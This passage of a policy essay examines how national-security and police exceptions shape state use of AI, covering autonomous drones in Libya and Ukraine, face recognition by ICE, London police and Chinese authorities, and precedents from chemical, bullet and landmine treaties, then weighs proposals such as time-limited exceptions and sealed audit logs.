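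The best-known report of autonomy in an internal conflict comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the government had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Autonomy is hard to establish from wreckage, because a drone that chose its target leaves much the same fragments as one that a pilot steered.

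### Ukraine as a counterexample

Weapons with more autonomy have spread fastest in Ukraine, where two states are at war and the law of war clearly applies. The main reason is jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and completes the attack without the link. A 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the think tank CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

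An attack is AI-assisted when a person selects the target and software only finishes the attack. Some Russian drones go further. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a model called the V2U that searches for and selects targets with onboard AI. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly steered itself too. Ukraine is a party to the war, but its engineers could take apart captured drones.

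Haiti's task force has had almost no outside supervision for 21 months and still uses human pilots, probably because pilots are cheap and gangs seldom jam their signals. This is strong evidence against the idea that disputed classification attracts autonomy. Armies buy autonomy when they need it, and so far they have needed it most against an enemy with good electronic warfare. If Haitian gangs bought jammers, the contractors could buy the guidance kits that armies use, and no AI law would require anyone to test them on a crowded street first.

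Ukraine is weaker evidence against the broader claim. Its drones are exempt from AI laws too. Both Russia and Ukraine have joined the 1977 protocol that requires states to review new weapons, but outsiders cannot see whether those reviews took place or what they covered. There is also far more reporting on the war in Ukraine. Thousands of drones explode every month, both sides publish videos of the attacks, and journalists and engineers examine the wreckage. A few autonomous drones in Sudan would attract much less attention.

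### Immigration enforcement and protests in the United States

Immigration enforcement in the United States is policing, so the government's civilian AI rules cover it. Since May 2025, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs a person's face in the street, and the app searches government databases for a match. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used it more than 100,000 times.

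The app is AI-assisted, since an agent decides whether to detain the person. The technology news site 404 Media reported testimony by a U.S. Customs and Border Protection official that the app had returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. An agent who trusts the app may not believe someone who gives her real name.

In the AI inventory that their department published in January 2026, both agencies classed the app as high-impact and already in use. ICE reported that it was still working on monitoring procedures and had not completed the impact assessment. Under the civilian memorandum, M-25-21, agencies must assess such a system before they use it, although they had until April 2026 to document compliance. A covered agency used a face-recognition app on the street for months before completing a basic check, and it did not need an exemption to do so.

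ICE also has software for choosing where to go. ELITE, a Palantir tool, maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each person is to be at an address, according to documents that 404 Media described in January 2026. If agents go to the blocks with the most high scores, they may stop residents who are not on any list. The score also does not measure whether a person may lawfully be deported, so even an accurate address could lead agents to someone who cannot be.

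In June 2025, CBP flew Predator drones, large aircraft piloted from the ground, over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. It had made similar flights in 2020, when the Department of Homeland Security recorded some 270 hours of video over 15 cities during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, according to the New York Times. Such flights don't require AI, but software can easily analyze the recordings later.

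In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. One part of the campaign appears to have been less automated. A senior ICE official testified at a later trial that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel, and had written reports on 100 to 200 people. In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the policy of targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

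In that case, as critics of carve-outs predict, officials used an exceptional label against people they had little reason to deport under ordinary immigration law. For some of the protesters, the government relied on a provision that lets the secretary of state find a person's presence harmful to American foreign policy, which is close to a self-judging exception. But a court could still hear the case, and the decisive evidence came from officials under oath. Making the list did not require AI, and the same list produced by AI would have raised the same constitutional problem.

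### Police systems that outsiders can check

In Britain, outsiders have been able to check police face recognition in some detail. South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, on a shopping street in 2017 and probably again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the force had used the technology unlawfully. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Britain had no AI statute, so the judges relied on privacy, data protection and equality law.

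London's Metropolitan Police publishes results for its live face recognition, which gives outsiders figures to debate. In the year to September 2025 it scanned about 3.1 million faces. The software produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which the force counted as false, and officers made 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate bias precisely, and the force may miss some errors because it counts its own.

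Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. His lawsuit ended in a 2024 settlement that forbids arrests based only on a face-recognition result and requires an audit of earlier cases. Winning these changes took about three years of litigation, and many people in his position would not have found a lawyer.

These police programmes support one half of the claim, because no intelligence service publishes comparable error counts, but they weaken the other half. London's cameras and ICE's phones use the same kind of software for policing, and neither falls under a military or national security exclusion, yet the public knows far more about the errors in London. The difference seems to depend more on whether courts can review the practice and whether the police publish their errors than on whether the use is labelled military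 or national security.

### Unrest and face recognition in China

The best quantitative evidence on when governments buy such software comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combines data on unrest with data on government purchases of face-recognition software. The unrest data cover 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, found in a database that extracts events from news reports. The purchases were picked out of almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

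The economists compared each prefecture (a district below the province) with itself over time. After a quarter with more unrest, local police bought more face-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. Something else, such as an economic shock, might cause both the protests and the purchases, so the economists also used local weather to predict unrest. People protest less in bad weather, and weather has no obvious effect on police budgets except through protests.

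The economists also used weather to study the harder question of whether the software works. Good weather normally brings more protests, but the increase was smaller in prefectures that had already bought a lot of face recognition. This evidence is indirect, because a prefecture that spends heavily on cameras may also hire more officers or censor more thoroughly. The economists could account for some differences between prefectures, such as wealth, but not all.

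Suppliers also gained. Companies that won a government contract for the technology produced about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years than before, including products for commercial customers. Police purchases after a protest may therefore pay for better face recognition in shops and offices. In this way, the effects of state surveillance can also spread into regulated markets without any agency transferring a system.

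In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists studied international trade in face recognition, using data on 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import face recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find the same pattern for American exports.

Both studies show that governments buy surveillance when they feel threatened, but neither tests the effect of a carve-out, because neither compares places with stronger and weaker legal oversight. Threatened governments are also the most likely to invoke national security, so exemptions and heavy surveillance would appear together even if the exemptions had no effect. To show that a carve-out increases surveillance, a study would have to separate its effect from that of unrest.

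Research on American police is more mixed. A 2022 study of more than 1,000 cities by Johnson and colleagues found that police use of face recognition was associated with larger racial disparities in arrests. A 2024 study of 268 cities by Johnson and other co-authors found lower rates of homicide and serious violence after police adopted it, and no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. The two results are compatible if the disparities arise mostly in arrests for lesser offences. Both studies depend on knowing which forces used the software and when, which is hard to establish because the United States has no national register of police tools.

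### What the inventories leave out

The United States has come closer than any other country to publishing a complete list of its government's AI uses. The inventory released in December 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses at civilian agencies, which marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not have to list theirs, and civilian agencies did not have to list national security systems. The inventory therefore has no entry for Maven, the military targeting software, or for any AI the intelligence agencies use to sort intercepted messages.

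An older figure gives some idea of the scale of the omission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects in early 2021, not counting classified work. In a 2023 audit, it found that 20 civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. The Pentagon, which is exempt, therefore had more than half as many projects in 2021 as all 20 agencies together had in the later audit. The counts are not strictly comparable, since a research project is different from a tool in daily use.

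The covered part of the record also has gaps. The GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 civilian inventories. Mobile Fortify was in use for about eight months before it appeared in an inventory, and the public first learned of it from leaked emails in June 2025.

The EU register cannot yet show where such AI is used, because its closed police section will not fill up until the duties start in December 2027, and it will leave out national security systems. Statewatch, a civil liberties group in London, calls the Act's secrecy rules for police and migration authorities a "silicon curtain", but it has compiled its own account of AI in EU agencies, including algorithmic profiling of travellers, face recognition at the police agency Europol and software for surveillance at sea. Researchers can do this for agencies that publish plans, tenders and reports, but they have much less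 material on intelligence services.

### What undercounting allows us to conclude

Weak oversight also leaves poor records, so any count of known cases will understate exempt agencies' use of AI by an unknown amount. Suppose a country's police run ten AI systems and outsiders learn about eight of them, along with three run by its intelligence service. If those three are half of the service's systems, it has six, fewer than the police, but if they are one in twenty, it has sixty. The three known cases are consistent with either total, so they cannot show that AI use is concentrated in the intelligence service.

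Critics sometimes treat an agency's silence as evidence, which would make their claim impossible to refute. A secretive agency may be running a dangerous system, a careful one or none. Visible cases can also mislead, because mistakes pass from one source to the next. Small Wars Journal, for example, reports that one strike on a gang leader's home killed 69 people, but 69 is the number of bystanders whom drones killed or injured in Haiti over three months.

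Known deaths are a minimum, so better reporting would probably raise the totals for Haiti and Sudan, though it could raise or lower the proportion of bystanders. Ukraine's lead in documented cases of autonomous attacks rules out the strong version of the claim, that autonomous weapons appear mainly where the applicable law is in dispute or police rules should apply. Less visible wars could still have had autonomous attacks that went undocumented.

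Comparing how different agencies use the same technology is less vulnerable to undercounting, because the comparison is about what outsiders can find out about systems they already know exist. Londoners can read how often the police's face recognition cameras were wrong, but people whom ICE photographs cannot look up an equivalent figure, and neither can anyone outside an intelligence service that uses face recognition. Only the intelligence service needs an exemption to keep its figure secret. ICE's record suggests that closing the exemption would help little unless someone independent could also demand the figure and stop the system if the agency refused.

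## How other weapons treaties handled police and internal use

Weapons treaties show the effects of exceptions for police and internal use over decades, which the AI Act is too new to do. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets police use some toxic chemicals. States banned expanding bullets in war in 1899, and police forces later adopted them. The 1997 landmine treaty makes no exception for police or internal security.

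### Why police may use tear gas and soldiers may not

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. It counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may therefore use riot control agents, such as tear gas, on protesters, but the Convention forbids states to use them as a method of warfare.

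American officials have objected to the idea that soldiers should not use gases that police use. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defended the use of gas in Vietnam by noting that police forces around the world used it. In 2003 Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called it awkward that troops could shoot someone but not use a riot control agent on him.

*Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, a 2017 journal article, explains the different rules for police and combat mainly by dose. The dose of a gas is its concentration in the air multiplied by the time a person breathes it. CS, the most common tear gas, disables people at 10 milligram-minutes per cubic metre or less, and the lowest estimate of its lethal dose is 25,000, at least 2,500 times higher. For the nerve agent sarin, the lethal dose is only twice the disabling dose. People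 on a street run away long before they reach a dangerous dose of CS, but people in a bunker cannot. By one calculation, a single CS grenade of a type American troops used in Vietnam reached the lethal dose in under two minutes in a shelter of ten cubic metres. A doctor in Vietnam once treated 20 to 30 people who had breathed high concentrations of CS, and half of them died. Using tear gas in battle can also lead to the use of worse chemicals.

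The arithmetic justifies police using a little gas in the open air, but not firing it into a prison cell. In *Development and use of riot control agents* (2025), Crowley and Dando, two chemical weapons specialists at the University of Bradford, describe frequent misuse in prisons and against protesters. They asked the treaty's member states for guidance on how much gas police may use. Such guidance still did not exist 28 years after the treaty took effect. Companies sell multi-barrel launchers and drones that can spread the gas over a whole crowd.

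The ban on battlefield use is also under strain. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions filled with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals. Laboratories approved by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, found the tear gas CS in samples from a trench where Ukraine said a Russian drone had dropped a grenade. In November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop, according to the Reuters report *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Western intelligence services think Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers into the open and then shoot them, which undercuts the claim that tear gas makes war more humane.

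### The Moscow theatre siege

Russia acted as if the police exception covered more than tear gas. On 23 October 2002 more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They wired the building with explosives, put 18 suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building.

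The official investigation found that the attackers killed five people during the siege and that another 125 died as a result of the storming, nearly all of them after breathing the gas. The security forces killed 40 attackers and shot most of the suicide bombers while they were unconscious. Russia's security service said that the gas was based on derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but kept the formula secret even from the investigators.

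Russia could argue that using the gas was law enforcement, since its forces were freeing hostages from criminals in its own capital. The treaty's wording supported this argument, because "law enforcement including domestic riot control" implies that police may use chemicals for purposes other than riot control. If the army had pumped the same gas into a Chechen bunker during the war, it would have violated the treaty's absolute ban on chemical weapons in armed conflict.

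Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights over the right to life. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the judges accepted the decision to storm the theatre because the attackers might have blown up everyone inside. They also held that the gas, though dangerous, was not a disproportionate measure, because it left the hostages a high chance of survival and made an explosion less likely. Russian law did not specify which weapons the security forces could use, but the judges excused this because the crisis was so exceptional.

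The judges ruled against Russia over the rescue. Hospitals had prepared surgeons for bomb and gunshot wounds when they needed toxicologists. Rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, where they could choke, and one hospital received 213 victims within half an hour. The mass evacuation began at least 80 minutes after the gas was released, yet nobody seems to have told the medics what they were treating until the evacuation was almost over. The judges accepted that the security service could keep its plan secret beforehand to prevent a leak, but saw no reason for it to stay silent once the gas was in use. They also found the investigation inadequate. The Moscow Times (2011) put the compensation at about 1.25 million euros.

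A government that used a new AI weapon in a similar emergency could probably expect the same treatment, with deference on its choice of weapon and strict review of its preparations. That would help victims afterward but leave the weapon available for the next emergency.

### Nineteen years to narrow one clause

The OPCW's scientific advisers noted concerns about such chemicals in April 2003, six months after the siege, according to OPCW's *Central Nervous System Acting Chemicals* (2017). Member states, led by Switzerland, discussed the problem at a 2013 review conference, and Australia's *Weaponisation of Central Nervous System Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2014) kept it on the agenda. By 2018, 42 states had signed a joint paper, OPCW's *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2018).

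The paper's scientific argument is that tear gas makes people run away, but drugs that act on the central nervous system make them fall down, so they lie in the cloud and keep breathing it. The right dose also depends on age, weight, health and other medicines, which nobody can control in a crowd. Russia replied that year that the Convention did not regulate police use of these aerosols.

On 1 December 2021, the member states decided in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. China, Iran and Russia voted against.

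The supporters won because they asked for an interpretation of the treaty rather than an amendment. A single vote against can block an amendment, but an interpretation needs the support of only two-thirds of the states that vote. *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties (CSP-26)* (Quinn, 2021) summarises the complaints of states that wanted every decision taken by consensus. Some of these states abstained for that reason.

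The drawback of this method is that governments dispute the decision's legal force. China, Iran, Russia and Syria declared that the conference had exceeded its powers and that the decision had no legal effect. Even South Korea, which co-sponsored the decision, said that it created no new obligations and only recorded a common understanding. Crowley and Dando consider it binding on all members. Their reading is more persuasive because the conference has the power to decide questions about the treaty and the decision applies an existing limit. But no court can readily overrule a government that disagrees.

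The decision also left gaps. Crowley and Dando (2024), in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, point out that it covers only aerosols, so it excludes true gases and darts loaded with the same drugs. It also excludes chemicals that incapacitate people by acting on parts of the body other than the central nervous system. The states did not define "CNS-acting" or list any chemicals. Russia's envoy made the same complaint and used it as a reason to reject the decision, telling TASS that some 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. Crowley and Dando instead want the OPCW to write the list.

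Allegations against Iran show why the gaps matter. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line against Iran, relays Israeli claims that Iran is developing weapons from anaesthetics, and newer claims that it has used chemicals on protesters. These allegations come from Iran's opponents, but even if they were true, Iran's lawyers could still use some of the gaps to defend its conduct.

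### Expanding bullets

An expanding bullet flattens when it hits a body. It leaves about 80 per cent of its energy there and tears a much larger wound than an ordinary military bullet of the 1890s, which passed through and left about 20 per cent. British troops used expanding bullets against colonial uprisings. In 1899 states banned their use in wars with each other because they caused more suffering than was needed to put a soldier out of action. Under customary law, the ban now also covers internal armed conflicts.

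Police like these bullets for the same physical reason. A bullet that stops in the attacker does not hit the person behind him, and it may stop him before he kills a hostage. Many police cartridges also carry less energy than rifle cartridges, so the wounds are usually less severe.

CILRAP, a centre for research on international law, says it is not fully settled whether the ban on expanding bullets binds soldiers doing police work. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, says some states and scholars now seem to make an exception for "police like" operations. In 2010, states made the use of these bullets in internal conflicts a war crime, but left law enforcement outside the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction.

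The US military's 2015 law of war manual argues that wide police use suggests states do not consider expanding bullets inherently inhumane. McNamara had made a similar argument about gas. In both cases, police use became a reason for armies to have the weapon. Most critics of AI exceptions worry about military systems reaching the police, but an army could also cite a police drone that fires pepper spray autonomously to justify having a similar weapon.

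### Landmines

Members of the 1997 landmine treaty agree never "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The treaty defines these as mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, so a charge that a soldier fires by wire after seeing the target is outside the ban. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses the same three triggers.

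The Mine Ban Treaty covers internal security without mentioning it. Peru's security forces had mined the ground around electricity pylons to stop Shining Path guerrillas from blowing them up. After Peru joined the treaty, it had to clear those mines like any others, whether the campaign against the guerrillas had been a war or a police operation.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion, not over internal use. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. Russia, China, India and the United States never joined. The United States had asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and stayed out when the other negotiators refused.

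### How much the scope clauses explain

The police clause in the chemical treaty explains why Russia could defend the gas it used in Moscow as lawful, and why it took 19 years to narrow that defence. The treaty plainly forbids the use of gas in Ukrainian trenches, and the clause contributes to that use at most slightly, by letting any member keep a supply of tear gas for its police.

Whether armies keep a rule seems to depend more on what they lose by keeping it than on whether it also binds the police. The ban on expanding bullets in war has largely held for over a century, probably because ordinary rifle bullets already disable people and go through cover better. Mines are useful to a small country with a long border and a dangerous neighbour, so the mine ban, which has the widest scope of the three treaties, is the one that lost members. Three treaties are too few to prove this, but none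 of them failed in war because it also bound the police.

### One scope for war and policing

The most direct way to fix AI rules is to make them cover every use of force by a state. A treaty on autonomous weapons would then have a rule for police and one for armies, and it would apply however a situation was classified. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International want this. Most states would give up little, since few police forces have a use for a weapon that chooses human targets by itself. But other members could then criticize their policing, which many governments dislike more than losing the weapon.

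The strongest objection to a treaty without a police exception is that states would refuse to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a police exception and 193 members, while the landmine treaty has none and about 160 members. But the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty because it wanted a military exception, so the comparison supports the objection less than it seems to. The objection is still serious for the AI Act, because lawmakers could not simply delete its national security exclusion, which rests on the EU's treaties.

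The 2021 vote suggests that states could get around the problem by accepting a police clause at the start and letting two-thirds of the members narrow it later. None of the ten states that lost that vote left the chemical treaty. By contrast, the CCW's 2001 extension to internal conflicts bound only the states that accepted it. Governments that understand that a later vote could narrow the clause will insist on consensus from the beginning, so supporters would first have to win the argument about voting rules.

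### Police rules until someone independent finds a war

Another proposal would apply the law-enforcement standard by default inside a state's own territory. The government could switch to combat rules only after a court or another independent body found that an armed conflict existed. The idea has few organised backers. Ecuador's Constitutional Court comes closest to a working model, although it reviewed emergency decrees rather than individual weapons.

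The main difficulty is that the law of war applies as soon as the facts meet the test, without a court ruling. If every rule required a judge's decision first, captured fighters would go without protections they should have from the first day. Soldiers facing a column of armed trucks cannot wait for a ruling either, because people could die during the delay. A hostile or timid court could also leave the army under the wrong rules for months.

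A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The protections of the law of war would apply at once, and soldiers could fight as the facts allowed, but the state could not use autonomous weapons or AI-generated target lists against people inside the country until the independent body had classified the conflict. The army would be somewhat slower but would keep all its other weapons. The body could work faster than the courts that judged past conflicts. The OPCW, for example, reported on the CS tear gas from the Ukrainian trench about two months after the attack. But that report did not identify the attacker, and classifying a conflict takes more evidence than a soil sample. The state would also hold most of that evidence.

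### Exceptions that expire

A time limit makes an exception lapse unless the government renews it. For example, an intelligence service might be allowed to run face recognition over a city for 90 days because of a bomb threat. After that, the cameras would return to police rules unless the service persuaded a judge that the threat continued. The EU's Court of Justice already requires something similar for bulk phone records. The drawbacks for the service are more paperwork and the risk of losing a useful tool in the middle of an investigation.

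Renewal can become a habit, as France's yearly renewals show. A stricter rule would require the service to report its results each time, such as how many matches it checked and how many were wrong. A judge who saw 20 renewals and no arrests would then have grounds to refuse another. The rule would also require the service to delete the data when the exception ends.

Time limits also cannot prevent a single irreversible act. Russia's security forces used their gas on one morning, which any sensible limit would have allowed. Time limits therefore suit surveillance much better than weapons.

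### Sealed logs and a cleared inspector

Secrecy is the government's best reason for a carve-out, so a fix that preserves secrecy has an advantage. The system would record each search, score, threshold, software version and human approval. Each entry could include a short code computed from the entry before it, so that altering or deleting an entry would break all the codes that follow. The agency would give an inspector the latest code every day. The inspector would learn nothing about the operation from the code, but could later open the log and use the code to check whether anyone had changed it.

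The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simple register, in which each member must declare the name and structure of every riot control agent it holds. By the end of 2015, 138 states had made declarations. They do not have to declare amounts, although the treaty's test for whether a holding is allowed depends on quantities. An AI register should avoid that mistake by listing how many people a system scans and where officers set the threshold.

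Judges have done more than governments to support this kind of check, for example in their rulings on bulk interception. Glukhin also showed how hard it is to prove that police ran a search when they had no duty to record it. The Moscow siege is a further reason for such checks. Total secrecy kept doctors from knowing what the gas was, but a few medics with clearance could have prepared the right treatment without warning the attackers.

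The state would have to pay for cleared staff and protect a store of records that foreign spies would want to steal. The harder problem is that the inspector sees only the systems that an agency chooses to log, so the agency could run a second program without logging it. A law could discourage this by presuming that a strike or arrest was unlawful if it relied on AI and left no log, but someone would first have to discover that AI was involved. Inspectors can also grow too close to the services they inspect, and the public could not tell.

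### Rules tied to the system

The last repair would copy the landmine treaty by basing duties on what a machine does. The duties would still apply if an army lent the machine to border guards or a minister relabelled it. For example, anyone running software that matches faces against a list would have to test it for errors before use and keep a log during use. The ICRC's proposal applies the same idea to weapons. Armies would have to do most of the extra work, because they would have to test and record systems that no AI law now covers, including during a war. Emergency defences against missiles could have their own exception, since software can tell a missile from a person.

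Defining a weapon by its design works for machines with a distinctive design, but much AI has none. An analyst can use the same general language model to summarise a report and to rank suspects. A rule that covers the model also covers every office that uses it, while a rule that leaves the model out does not apply to the ranking of suspects. The drafters of the chemical treaty faced the same difficulty, since fentanyl is a medicine in hospitals but was used as a weapon in the Moscow theatre siege. They therefore defined chemical weapons by purpose, which led to the argument about law enforcement.

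The 2021 decision combined the two approaches. It ruled that police could not claim the exception for one kind of chemical released in one form. AI rules could likewise deny the exception for face matching connected to a weapon, or for software that scores a whole population for arrest. For the language model, the rule would have to cover ranking people for arrest or attack, whatever tool the analyst used. Nobody outside the agency would know that the analyst had asked for such a ranking unless the request was logged.
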